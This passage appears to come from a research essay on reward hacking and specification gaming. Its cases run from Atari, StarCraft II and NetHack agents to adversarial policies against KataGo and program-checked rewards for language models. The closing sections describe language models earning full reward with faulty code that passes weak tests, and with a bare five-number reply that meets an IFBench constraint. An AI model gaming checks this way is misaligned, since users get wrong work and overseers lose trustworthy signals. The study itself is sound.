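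This difference affects what further training does. Ordinary learning failures aside, an agent that trains longer on an exact score gets more of that score, and the only risk is to whatever the score leaves out. With a fixed reward model, longer training can lower performance on the stated standard itself, as it did for the game scores of Ibarz and colleagues and the gold rewards of Gao and colleagues. Karpathy was describing this problem when he said that RLHF can't run for long. A common precaution is to penalize the policy for moving away from where it started. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

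Stopping early might also have kept the boat out of the lagoon, if it ever raced before it learned to circle, but its score would have given the researchers no reason to stop. Estimation error is easier to detect, because researchers can collect new judgements on the policy's latest behaviour and compare them with the reward model's predictions. Other warning signs take less effort to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how probable the same answers were under the policy with and without the rubric in its instructions. The difference tracked the panel's reward closely in all four main runs. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped improving around the middle of training, while the verifier's reward was still climbing. Ackermann and colleagues found that the policy's updates grew larger as it began to exploit the judge, and that penalising this growth prevented the collapse. Neither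 signal would have revealed the grasping robot's failure, since people labelling new footage from the same camera would still have judged that it was doing well.

The repairs differ as well. To correct a reward model, people can go on labelling while the agent trains, and mark the exploit as bad once it shows up in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. Gao and colleagues estimate what such updating is worth. If a policy covers the same distance in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each and the same constants throughout, the gold reward at the end is higher by

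$$\beta\, d \log k$$

On these assumptions, a policy trained in four rounds can move four times as far before the gold reward peaks. They expect this relationship to fail when the rounds get too short. Adding rounds also doesn't correct faults that the raters share, as with the grasping robot, where the researchers had to change what the raters could see.

An exact score doesn't improve with more data. Someone has to find the flaw in the rule and write a better one, which may have its own loophole. But the correction is permanent. If the makers of CoastRunners stopped the targets in the lagoon from reappearing, no later agent could earn points by circling there, however long it trained. A reward model that has learned from a few hundred labels to give circling a low reward may still give a high reward to another manoeuvre that no rater has seen.

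## How often game scores part from good play

Stopping the targets in the lagoon from reappearing would fix CoastRunners but not other games. If failures like the boat's are rare, researchers can keep using game scores and fix the few bad ones. They have reported comparable behaviour in five Atari games, StarCraft II and NetHack, but not all of these cases are evidence against game scores. In StarCraft II, the researchers had written the reward themselves, and in several of the Atari games the agent's strange way of playing also scored poorly.

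### Loops in five Atari games

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs away from a coyote and gets points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Human players try to stay alive and reach the next level. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, note that agents typically outscore people with "a score exploit that differs greatly from human play". According to Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, the agent dies on purpose at a precise moment to repeat part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second.

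The second level takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call the habit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy make it worse, although a quite different policy would do better. An agent that had mastered the second level would presumably score more by moving on, whereas the boat could not have raised its score by racing better.

Clark and Amodei had suggested human demonstrations as a remedy for the boat's behavior. Hester and colleagues' agent first imitated recorded human games, then learned from the points as well. In Road Runner it beat the best human score in its recordings, 20,200. It outscored an agent without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps, after which the two scored about the same. Hester and colleagues don't describe how their agent played, but the similar scores suggest that it may have learned the same exploit. They had fewer demonstrations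 for Road Runner than for any other game.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while enemies give chase, and finishing one pyramid leads to the next. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on Q\*bert and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each copy play one game, and moved the network towards the 50 copies that had scored highest. One resulting agent jumped off the pyramid to lure an enemy over the edge. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy earned it a new one, so it could repeat the jump again and again without finishing the pyramid.

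Here the training procedure used the game's own points, without the clipping or discounting that many Atari agents get. But the loop also depended on how training games ended. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let them continue after the first death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. If they had ended at the first death, the new life would have been no use to the agent. Machado and colleagues' recommendation to end a run only when the game is over therefore also lets an agent learn that dying can lead to more points.

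Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, list three more Atari games in which the agent kept repeating a path that brought a small reward each time: Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist. They credit the observation to Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*. In Elevator Action, the player is a spy who steals documents and escapes from a building; in Kangaroo, a kangaroo who climbs up to free her young; and in Bank Heist, a robber who raids banks while the police chase him.

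Pan and colleagues describe these paths as suboptimal, meaning the agents could have scored more by doing something else. Human records show how much more was available in two of the games, but Elevator Action has no registered record. The table takes the records and Rainbow's scores from *GDI* (2021), and the scores of three later agents from *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). The agents' scores are published averages, and these agents did not necessarily loop.

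| Game | Human record | Rainbow (200 million frames of training) | R2D2 (10 billion) | NGU (35 billion) | Agent57 (100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 1,424,600 | 14,638 | 14,112 | 35,100 | 24,034 |
| Bank Heist | 82,058 | 1,358 | 46,286 | 17,400 | 23,072 |

In Bank Heist, R2D2 scored 34 times as much as Rainbow, so an agent that circles for small rewards there could score far more by playing differently. Its failure is more like that of the Atari agents that never learned to serve at Tennis than that of the boat. In Kangaroo, even the best of these agents reached only 2.5 percent of the record. The records are limited as evidence because a total doesn't show how the player earned it. A record holder may have farmed points, like the Asteroids players who waited for saucers.

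Time limits also affect how many points an agent can score by looping. Toromanoff and colleagues object to limits on playing time because people set their records over several hours. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where an agent never dies, the score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute limit. They propose ending a run only after five minutes without any reward, with a limit of 100 hours in practice. That rule stops agents that are completely stuck, but an agent that collects reward every few seconds by looping would never trigger it and could continue for the full 100 hours.

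### Damage to shields in StarCraft II

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge tests cooperation in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. In an account published by Dharna and colleagues, Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the challenge's designers, describes how agents exploited its reward. The researchers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy, and rewarded them for reducing the enemy's hit points or shield points. But units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, slowly regain their shields. The agents learned to spare enemies they could have killed, wait for their shields to recover and attack them again.

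In an invented example, an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Killing it without letting the shield recover earns 150 points. Agents that strip the shield and let it recover four times before killing the enemy earn 350. The researchers could have removed this incentive by deducting a point for every shield point the enemy regained. Stripping the shield and letting it recover would then have earned no net reward, as with potential-based shaping.

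The game's makers had no part in this reward, so the case doesn't count against using a game's own score and, if anything, supports researchers who prefer scores written by someone else. It also shows that a reward experts write for a specific purpose can contain the same kind of loop as a scoring system meant for human players.

### NetHack, where the score replaced winning

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 with a clear goal. The player must go down through around 50 levels, find an amulet and bring it back to the surface. Players call this ascending. The program generates a new dungeon for every game, death is final, and a winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

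A program can easily detect an ascension, so researchers could reward exactly what players want. But as Dharna and colleagues explain, winning is so rare that a reward for winning alone gives an agent nothing to learn from. Untrained agents and slightly better ones all get zero reward, so training has no basis for favouring the better ones. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches deeper levels. They know that this score is a substitute for winning, whereas the CoastRunners researchers assumed that the score would favour finishing.

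Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues ran a NetHack competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and received 631 submissions. Their paper, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), gives an idea of how well the game's score substitutes for winning. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, but the average in a sample of 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million, more than 570 times as many. The best program had a median score of 5,300, and no program came close to winning.

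These figures support the score as a measure of skill at the low end of the scale. A program that typically gets 5,300 points is a poor player, and Hambro and colleagues say that the score generally corresponds to good play. But the score does not reliably separate winners from losers. When the best program played as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, it scored more than 30,000 points in about one game in 20. It lost all of those games, though each score was more than twice the lowest score possible for a win. Some experts try to win with as few points as they can, and an agent with the same aim would have to avoid most of the actions that earn points.

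The organizers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. A single win in the 4,096 test games would have put an entry ahead of all the others, whatever its median score. No entry won a game, so median score decided the ranking.

That criterion affected how the programs played. The competition rotated the starting characters, and a median doesn't improve when the strongest characters do even better, so the participants had reason to concentrate on the weak ones. Hambro and colleagues found that some programs stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous. This protects a weak character but makes winning impossible. It probably helps explain why so many characters starved, since an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food. Some programs also ended a game early once they reached a certain score, to avoid using up the competition's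 time limit.

Dharna and colleagues say that many high-scoring agents "learned" to camp on the early levels, which may wrongly suggest that the agents themselves found the gap between scoring and winning. Hambro and colleagues call staying on the early levels intentional, and the top three entries overall were bots programmed by hand, without neural networks. At least some of the camping was therefore probably a decision by programmers who knew both the aim of the game and how the organizers would rank them. The case is good evidence that the ranking could reward something other than progress towards a win, but weaker evidence of what learning algorithms do with NetHack's score.

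### Learning NetHack from a language model's preferences

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) later examined what agents learn when trained on NetHack's score, and compared the score with a reward learned from the preferences of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. NetHack often prints a short message about what has just happened, such as "The door opens." The researchers collected messages from games played by an agent at various stages of its training. They showed the language model two messages at a time and asked which it preferred, letting it choose neither. Then they fitted a small neural network to the answers with the formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for human comparisons.

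The network gives each message *m* a value *r*(*m*). Before passing it to the agent as a reward, Klissarov and colleagues changed it in two ways:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^{\beta} & \text{if } r(m) \geq \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold ε removes low values, which are mostly noise. *N*(*m*) counts how often the message has appeared in the current game, and β sets how quickly the reward shrinks with repetition. If β is 1, the hundredth appearance of a message earns a hundredth of the reward for the first. The boat's thousandth target was worth as many points as its first, but a reward of this form would have made looping much less rewarding, and the boat would soon have gained more by going somewhere new.

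Agents that learned only from this reward got higher NetHack scores than agents trained on the score, and agents that learned from both did best. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the language model's preferences reward useful steps early. For example, opening a door earns no points, but it leads to rooms where the agent can earn them. Human feedback had a similar advantage in Enduro, where it rewarded progress towards overtaking.

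The learned reward still depended partly on the score. The instructions to the language model mentioned maximizing the score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper, and the messages came from games played by an agent that was being trained on the score. A version without hints about the game still performed well, but not as well.

The agents also played differently. Those trained only on the score hurried down the dungeon, because new levels bring points and more gold, and met dangerous monsters before they were strong enough to fight them. Those trained only on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which Klissarov and colleagues consider closer to how people play. The programmers in the 2021 competition had responded to the same score by keeping their characters near the surface. NetHack's score can favour going down too fast or not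 going down at all, depending on the player's ability and how the results are combined.

In another task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives deeper than the fifth level of the dungeon. The researchers' software gave a reward of 50 when the oracle appeared next to the agent's character. With this reward and the learned one together, agents succeeded in about 30 percent of games but almost never left the first level. They had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which makes the character hallucinate. While the character hallucinates, the game displays monsters as other creatures. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it. If the character survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle, and the software counted this as success.

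The check was exact, but it identified a neighbouring creature only by its appearance. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", because agents did not learn the trick from the task reward alone, and the learned reward alone led to sensible play. A simpler explanation is that the check was already faulty and the learned reward made the agent good enough to exploit it. An agent has to survive for thousands of steps before a yellow mold turns up, and agents trained only on the task reward could not survive that long.

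When the researchers reworded their instructions to the language model without really changing the meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real oracle. They also tried a stricter check that counted success only when the character was not hallucinating. Agents still did well on it, though they succeeded less often. The stricter check is the more reliable fix, because nobody could have predicted the effect of the rewording.

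### Whether better agents do worse

If skill helps an agent reach a loophole, more capable agents should exploit faulty rewards more often. Pan and colleagues tested this in four simulations. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and also measured the agents against a yardstick that the researchers had chosen and called the true reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and recorded whether the true reward fell.

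| Simulation | What counted as the true reward | Fault in the agent's reward | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | The same | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes |
| Traffic | The same | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes |
| Traffic | The same | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes |
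| Covid policy | Health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | No |
| Covid policy | The same | Political costs left out | Yes |
| Riverraid | Staying alive while flying smoothly | Too little weight on smooth flight | No |
| Riverraid | The game's score | Staying alive while shooting as little as possible | No |
| Diabetes | Expected cost of treatment | Health risk in place of cost | Yes |

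In the third row, the agents controlled some of the cars on a road where traffic joins a highway, and their reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations. In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks reached a certain size, so the results from smaller agents gave little warning.

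Riverraid, the only Atari game in the study, turned out differently. The player flies a plane over a river and gets points for destroying enemies. In one test, Pan and colleagues trained agents to survive with as few shots as possible and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger agents fired less but flew better, survived much longer, and collected points for passing checkpoints, so their scores went up. (Some agents also exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

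In the other Riverraid test, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did. Both rewards rose at first, then the agent's own reward kept rising while the true reward fell. Whether a more capable agent earns less true reward can therefore depend on whether it was improved by a larger network or by longer training.

None of the nine tests used a game's score as the suspect reward. Where the score appears by name, it is the yardstick for judging the suspect reward, so the five failures out of nine don't show how often scores fail. Other choices of yardstick are open to question too. In the diabetes simulation, larger agents lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who has to choose the cheapest treatment, but it would be a success for a patient with good insurance.

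### The case for trusting most scores

The best evidence that game scores reflect good play comes from agents that were not trying to maximize them. The Riverraid agents learned to survive without shooting, and their scores rose as their flying improved. Klissarov's agents followed a language model's idea of good play and got better NetHack scores. Both results would be unlikely if scores were arbitrary. People have refined many games over years so that better players get more points, and researchers can usually trust the score to show which of two weak agents plays better.

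A score that tracks skill in agents with other goals can stop tracking it when agents pursue the score itself. Pan and colleagues found that their proxies and true rewards mostly had a clear positive correlation, even when optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward. The points in CoastRunners were probably a proxy of this kind.

The evidence is harder to interpret because most agents are weak. Under the rules of Toromanoff and colleagues, Rainbow reached a median of 2.8 percent of the human record and beat the record in only three of 58 games. In the other games, the agents were still far from showing the best way to score. Some loops will disappear as agents improve, as the one in Bank Heist apparently can. In other games, the score may look harmless only because no agent has yet been good enough to find a loop like the one in CoastRunners.

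Counting the known cases doesn't give a rate either. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes from across machine learning because they were surprising, so people had little reason to submit accounts of agents that played normally. Chrabaszcz and colleagues and Toromanoff and colleagues mention their loops in passing, after watching agents they had trained for other reasons. The five Atari games with reported loops make up 8 percent of the 61 games Toromanoff and colleagues used, but that figure could be too low, because researchers often publish scores without describing the play behind them. It could also be too high as a measure of faulty scores, because at least three of the five loops also hurt the agent's score.

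A survey would have to start with a list of games that someone chose before seeing how agents play them, as Bellemare and colleagues did when they drew their test games at random. It would also need a standard of good play independent of the score. Experienced players could compare recordings with the points hidden, much as Christiano and colleagues' raters did. The researchers would first have to decide whether the players should judge by the makers' instructions or by their own idea of a good game. For NetHack, the number of wins could serve as the standard once agents can win at all.

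The researchers would then have to train several kinds of agent on the unaltered score, save each one at many stages of training, and look for cases where the judges prefer an earlier version of an agent to a later one that scores higher. In each case, they would have to check whether a known policy, perhaps a human record holder's, scores higher still without the odd behaviour. If so, the agent has got stuck on a weaker strategy, and the score may be sound. The researchers would also have to vary the time limit and the treatment of lost lives, since both can decide whether a loop scores more than normal play. The judges would also need to see recordings of skilled people, some of whom would be farming points too.

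Even a survey like this would leave much uncertainty if it covered only the usual Atari games. Suppose it tested 57 games and found that the score diverged from good play in five. If the 57 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 19 percent. But they are not a random sample of games in general, since they all come from one console and mostly from a few years around 1980.

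## Whether winning a board game escapes the problem

Go and chess give an agent nothing to collect along the way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned both games by playing against itself, and its reward was the result of each game. If its makers only wanted a program that wins, the reward was the same as their intent, and AlphaZero is a counterexample to the view that every written reward is a stand-in for what the designer wants. Karpathy relied on this kind of agreement between reward and intent when he contrasted AlphaGo's training with RLHF.

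Two writers on an online forum argued about AlphaZero. One held that its reward doesn't approximate anything more complicated, because winning completely describes what DeepMind's programmers wanted. The other accepted this but thought it trivial, because a game can supply the reward directly, leaving no gap between the reward and the goal. Even then, somebody designed that reward, often to represent a human idea, and for something like a self-driving car, finding the right reward is much of the work.

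The second writer conceded a lot by changing "every reward is a proxy" to "most rewards worth studying are proxies". The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it leaves AlphaZero as an exception. Whether AlphaZero really is an exception depends on how a win differs from a points total, and on whether people who train programs to win have been satisfied with the wins they got.

### Why a win has no lagoon

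The rules of chess define winning, and the game has no other measure of success. Suits's argument that rules create the goal of a game therefore works much better for chess than for CoastRunners, which has both a points counter and a finishing order.

A win also comes only once, and the game is then over. Let *z* be the result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every reward before the last move is zero, so if the game ends after *T* more steps, the return is

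$$G = \gamma^{T-1} z$$

If a player who is going to win spends *k* moves circling beforehand, the return is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. The return shrinks if γ is below 1 and stays the same if γ is 1, so circling never increases it. The CoastRunners boat gained points on every circle because its reward arrived during play and play continued afterwards.

A losing player benefits from delay. If *z* is −1, a later loss brings the return closer to zero, and if the game never ends, the return is zero. An Atari agent could similarly avoid losing at Tennis by never serving. Board games have rules against endless play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that most versions of Go include a superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position. In chess, a player can claim a draw when a position keeps recurring.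 Human players needed these rules too, so they existed long before anyone trained an agent.

Finally, a two-player board game has an opponent who loses when the agent wins, and so has a reason to learn to counter any trick that works. The boat had no opponent trying to keep it out of the lagoon. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent and improves along with it. Self-play also avoids the problem with NetHack, where wins were too rare to learn from. When two equally bad players play Go, one of them usually wins, so the agent has wins to learn from at the start.

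### A win that human players would have scored as a loss

A program can reward a win only if it can tell who has won, and in Go this can be difficult. Players take turns to place stones and try to surround territory. Either may pass instead, and two passes in a row end the game. Stones that could not avoid capture often remain inside enemy territory at that point. Human players agree that these stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee.

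Software can't hold that conversation, so researchers commonly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone on the board as alive. A player gets one point for each of their stones and for each empty intersection in an area that touches only their stones. An empty area that touches both colours scores for neither player.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program they call the adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary took a small corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo had surrounded nearly everything. KataGo could easily have captured those stones, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

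The scoring method can change who wins, as an invented example shows. Suppose each side has played 50 stones on a 361-point Go board. Black, the adversary, has a corner of 60 points (30 stones and 30 empty points) and 20 weak stones elsewhere. White has 50 stones outside the corner and gets the usual compensation of 6.5 points for moving second. The other 231 points are empty and touch both colours, so they count for neither side under Tromp-Taylor rules. Black wins by 80 points to 56.5. Two human players would remove the 20 weak stones and count everything outside the corner for White, who would win by 307.5 points to 60.

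The adversary won 999 of 1,000 games against KataGo without search, meaning that KataGo played its neural network's first choice without looking ahead. Even without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. Search made the attack much harder. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues first reported a 54 percent win rate at 64 visits, but later wrote on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that the attack's limit was around 8 visits, where the adversary won 87.8 percent of games.

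Go players objected in the forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, pointing out that KataGo had won these games by a huge margin under the rules that people use. Its developer had built it for human players, and one critic thought it deserved congratulations for playing as they would want instead of following a computer's scoring rule.

One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo's network receives the current rules as input, and that it would have lost the published games under every rule set of this type it had supported. KataGo had trained on a version of Tromp-Taylor that excuses a player from capturing dead stones, but only inside territory whose walls would survive any number of enemy moves in a row. The walls in these games were not that secure. Wang and colleagues add that they had switched off the options that make KataGo pass more readily against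 people. Some critics then withdrew their claim that KataGo had been playing a different game. KataGo also stopped passing when it searched ahead, which supports the authors, since a program that was merely following human custom would have kept passing.

So KataGo lost the game it had trained to win, but the critics' objection still matters for the reward. Wang and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor rules because software could not automatically apply the rule sets of the online server where people play. They replaced a result that depends on the players' agreement with an exact one that a computer could calculate. The exact result is a very good stand-in. A player who knows the rule can capture the dead stones before passing without losing points, because a stone placed in one's own territory counts as much as the empty point it covers. The two ways of scoring give different results only when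 somebody passes too early, and the adversary had learned to make this happen.

### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had useful moves, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. A second adversary, trained against the altered program, won without relying on the scoring rule. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The game analysis on the *Adversarial policies in Go* website describes this as a trap that a person would easily see and avoid. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

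This attack also worked when KataGo searched deeply. The adversary won 97.3 percent of games at 4,096 visits per move and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million, a search that takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the improved networks. One again captured rings and won 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Another won 91 percent at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones where the superko rule stopped it from recapturing. KataGo had trained under superko, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids.

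None of this shows that a win was the wrong reward for KataGo. Whenever it lost its ring of stones, it lost the game, so a better policy would have earned more reward. KataGo had not learned to avoid this trap through self-play, probably because copies of itself never set it.

The adversary was also rewarded for winning, and it won almost every game against KataGo, which beats professionals. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues wanted to expose a weakness in KataGo, so the reward suited their purpose. A researcher who had used the same reward hoping to train a strong Go player would have been as disappointed as OpenAI's researchers were with the boat. Wins against one fixed opponent exactly measure success against that opponent, but they are only a proxy for skill at Go, because a player can win by exploiting weaknesses that other opponents don't share.

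### Why KataGo's author wanted more than wins

A program rewarded only for winning gets nothing extra for winning by more. AlphaGo was known for "slack" moves late in the game, which gave away points when it was far enough ahead to win anyway. A commenter in the forum discussion found this annoying and said that people generally do care about the final score.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gave KataGo an extra reward for the points margin. He said he did this because people would use the program to analyse their own games and because it should play well in handicap games, where the weaker side starts with extra stones. Someone studying a game wants to know if one move was worth three points more than another, but a program rewarded only for winning rates the two equally if both win. In a handicap game, such a program may start so far behind that it rates all its moves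 as about equally hopeless.

If *x* is the final margin, negative for a loss, KataGo looks for moves that maximize the expected value of

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, *b* is the width of the board and *x*₀ is the margin the network currently predicts. Wu set *c* to 0.5 at first and to 0.4 after two days of training. Because the arctangent levels off, the second term stays between −*c* and *c*. It is therefore only slightly higher for an enormous win than for a large one, so the program gains little by gambling on an enormous win.

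The formula can still favour a larger margin over a more certain win. Suppose KataGo expects to win by 20 points on a full-sized board, and one move makes that result certain. Another move will either win by 30 or lose by 10. With *c* at 0.4, the extra ten points are worth about 0.12, while the loss lowers the total from 1 to about −1.26. The formula favours the risky move as long as the chance of losing is below about 5 percent. A program that counted only wins would choose the safe move however small that chance was.

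Wu accepted this trade because he wanted a program that was useful to people as well as hard to beat. DeepMind's reward was right for a program that had to win matches, but it would have left out part of what Wu wanted. His addition also shows that points are not dangerous in themselves. KataGo's margin is a points total, like the boat's score, but the program receives it only once, at the end of the game, so it cannot add to the total by circling as the boat did.

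### AlphaStar and the speed of its hands

In StarCraft II, players command armies in real time, and the winner is as clear as in chess. But speed matters so much that a player who can give every soldier in a battle a separate order several times a second may win with a poor plan.

DeepMind had thought about this before it built AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced a version of the game for research, describes an interface that copies the human one as closely as possible. People typically make 30 to 300 actions a minute, and professionals often exceed 500 for short periods. In the paper's experiments, agents acted once every eight frames, or about 180 times a minute, which the paper describes as reasonable for an intermediate player. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says the research software restricts the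 rate of actions "to ensure a fair comparison between AI and human".

*Towards Human-Like RL* (2023) reports that without such a limit, AlphaStar sometimes peaked at 900 or even 1,500 actions a minute (25 a second), against at most 600 for human players. The paper likewise presents the limit as a way to make the comparison with people fair.

The rules of StarCraft II set no speed limit because human hands already limit how fast people can play, so a win at 1,500 actions a minute is still a win. Wanting a fair comparison with human players makes sense only if a win was supposed to show something besides fast reactions, presumably good strategy. The reward was 1 whether the agent won through strategy or speed.

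The remedy restricted the agent's actions and left the reward unchanged. This is often simpler than penalising speed in the reward, because nobody has to decide how many fast clicks a victory is worth. But the limit has to be a number, and that number is a proxy too. A cap on the average rate would let an agent save its actions for the decisive battle. If it were allowed 180 actions a minute, it could act 25 times a second for seven seconds and then wait out the rest of the minute. A fixed gap between actions prevents such bursts, but the agent could still place every click perfectly, which people can't do, so equal rates may still favour the machine.

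### What the victory was for

AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol is famous largely for a move in the second game, when AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. He also describes how AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, worked out the standard corner openings and then replaced some with its own, which professionals now study.

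AlphaGo's reward did not depend on new ideas. It found them by searching for wins, because DeepMind, by luck or judgment, had picked a game in which playing to win produces them. If AlphaGo had beaten Lee by passing at the right moment and leaving dead stones on the board for a computer to count, it would have received the same reward, but probably no one at DeepMind would have been satisfied.

A defender of the first forum writer can answer that this confuses what the programmers wanted the program to do with why they wanted it. Nguyen's distinction between the goal of a game and the purpose of playing it supports this answer. If having a further purpose made a goal a proxy, almost every goal would be one, and the word would no longer distinguish chess from CoastRunners. The two cases do differ, since OpenAI's researchers would have rejected the boat's policy as a solution to the task they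 had set, while DeepMind's researchers had no such complaint about AlphaZero.

The designers' purpose matters in practice when an agent can win in a way that defeats that purpose. AlphaZero had little opportunity to do this, because it played a copy of itself under rules that fixed every legal move. KataGo's adversary had more, because it could exploit a blind spot in a fixed opponent, and so did AlphaStar, because human hands did not limit its play. A reward for winning fully specifies the result the designers want under the stated rules, but not how they want the game played or what they hope to show by winning. They have to secure those through their choice of rules, opponents and permitted actions, or by adding to the reward, as Wu did.

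## Whether program-checked rewards for language models are true rewards

DeepMind could reward AlphaZero for winning because a program can determine who won a game of chess. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't have answers that a program can check this way, so developers at first trained chatbots with reward models. But a program can check the answers to some questions, and since 2025 developers have relied heavily on rewards based on these checks, called verifiable rewards.

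### How a program's verdict trains a model

The developer needs a large stock of problems and a program that can check the answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program usually gives 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to one that fails. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average reward of all *n* answers to the same problem:

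$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. (The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.)

Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the developer has stored the solution, 5,050. If three of the model's eight answers end in 5,050, those three each have an advantage of 5/8 and the other five each have −3/8. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The program compares only the final number, so an answer that reaches 5,050 by bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one.

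To check code, the program runs tests. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression with first term *a* and difference *d*. The correct formula is *a* + (*n* − 1)*d*, and a faulty version uses *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. With *a* = 1, *n* = 5 and *d* = 2, the correct function returns 9 and the faulty one returns 7, so a test with these values catches the fault. But if every test used *d* = 0, both functions would return *a*, and the faulty one would earn the full reward.

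Karpathy welcomed training with program-checked rewards in a December 2025 post. He called it the new major stage in building a language model and said that models had learned from it to break problems into intermediate calculations (quoted in Willison, 2025). The fuller text, *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), describes the reward functions as "objective (non-gameable)" and explains that developers could therefore train against them for much longer. In his view, RLHF had lacked this. But he has also complained that reward functions are easy to game, which is hard to reconcile with "non-gameable", and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports the complaint.

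### A win at Go or points in CoastRunners

Like a win at Go, a verifiable reward usually comes once, at the end. The model receives it for a finished answer, so it can't keep collecting reward within one answer as the CoastRunners boat did by circling. It can, however, learn a trick that passes the check on many problems, and unlike in Go, there is no opponent trying to counter it.

A program-checked reward establishes less than a win in Go does. The rules of Go define a win, but a program can pass its tests and still be incorrect, because the user might run it on inputs the tests didn't try. Comparing a final number with a stored solution is safer, provided the stored solution is right and the user wants only the number.

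Some checkers are much closer to the points counter in CoastRunners. The IFBench benchmark adds a constraint to each request, such as including exactly five numbers in the answer, and a program checks only whether the answer meets the constraint, not whether it addresses the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) show that a poor answer can therefore get full credit. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request without a constraint, it wrote an explanation that three language models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. With the five-number constraint, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this answer full credit, while the three models rated it 2.

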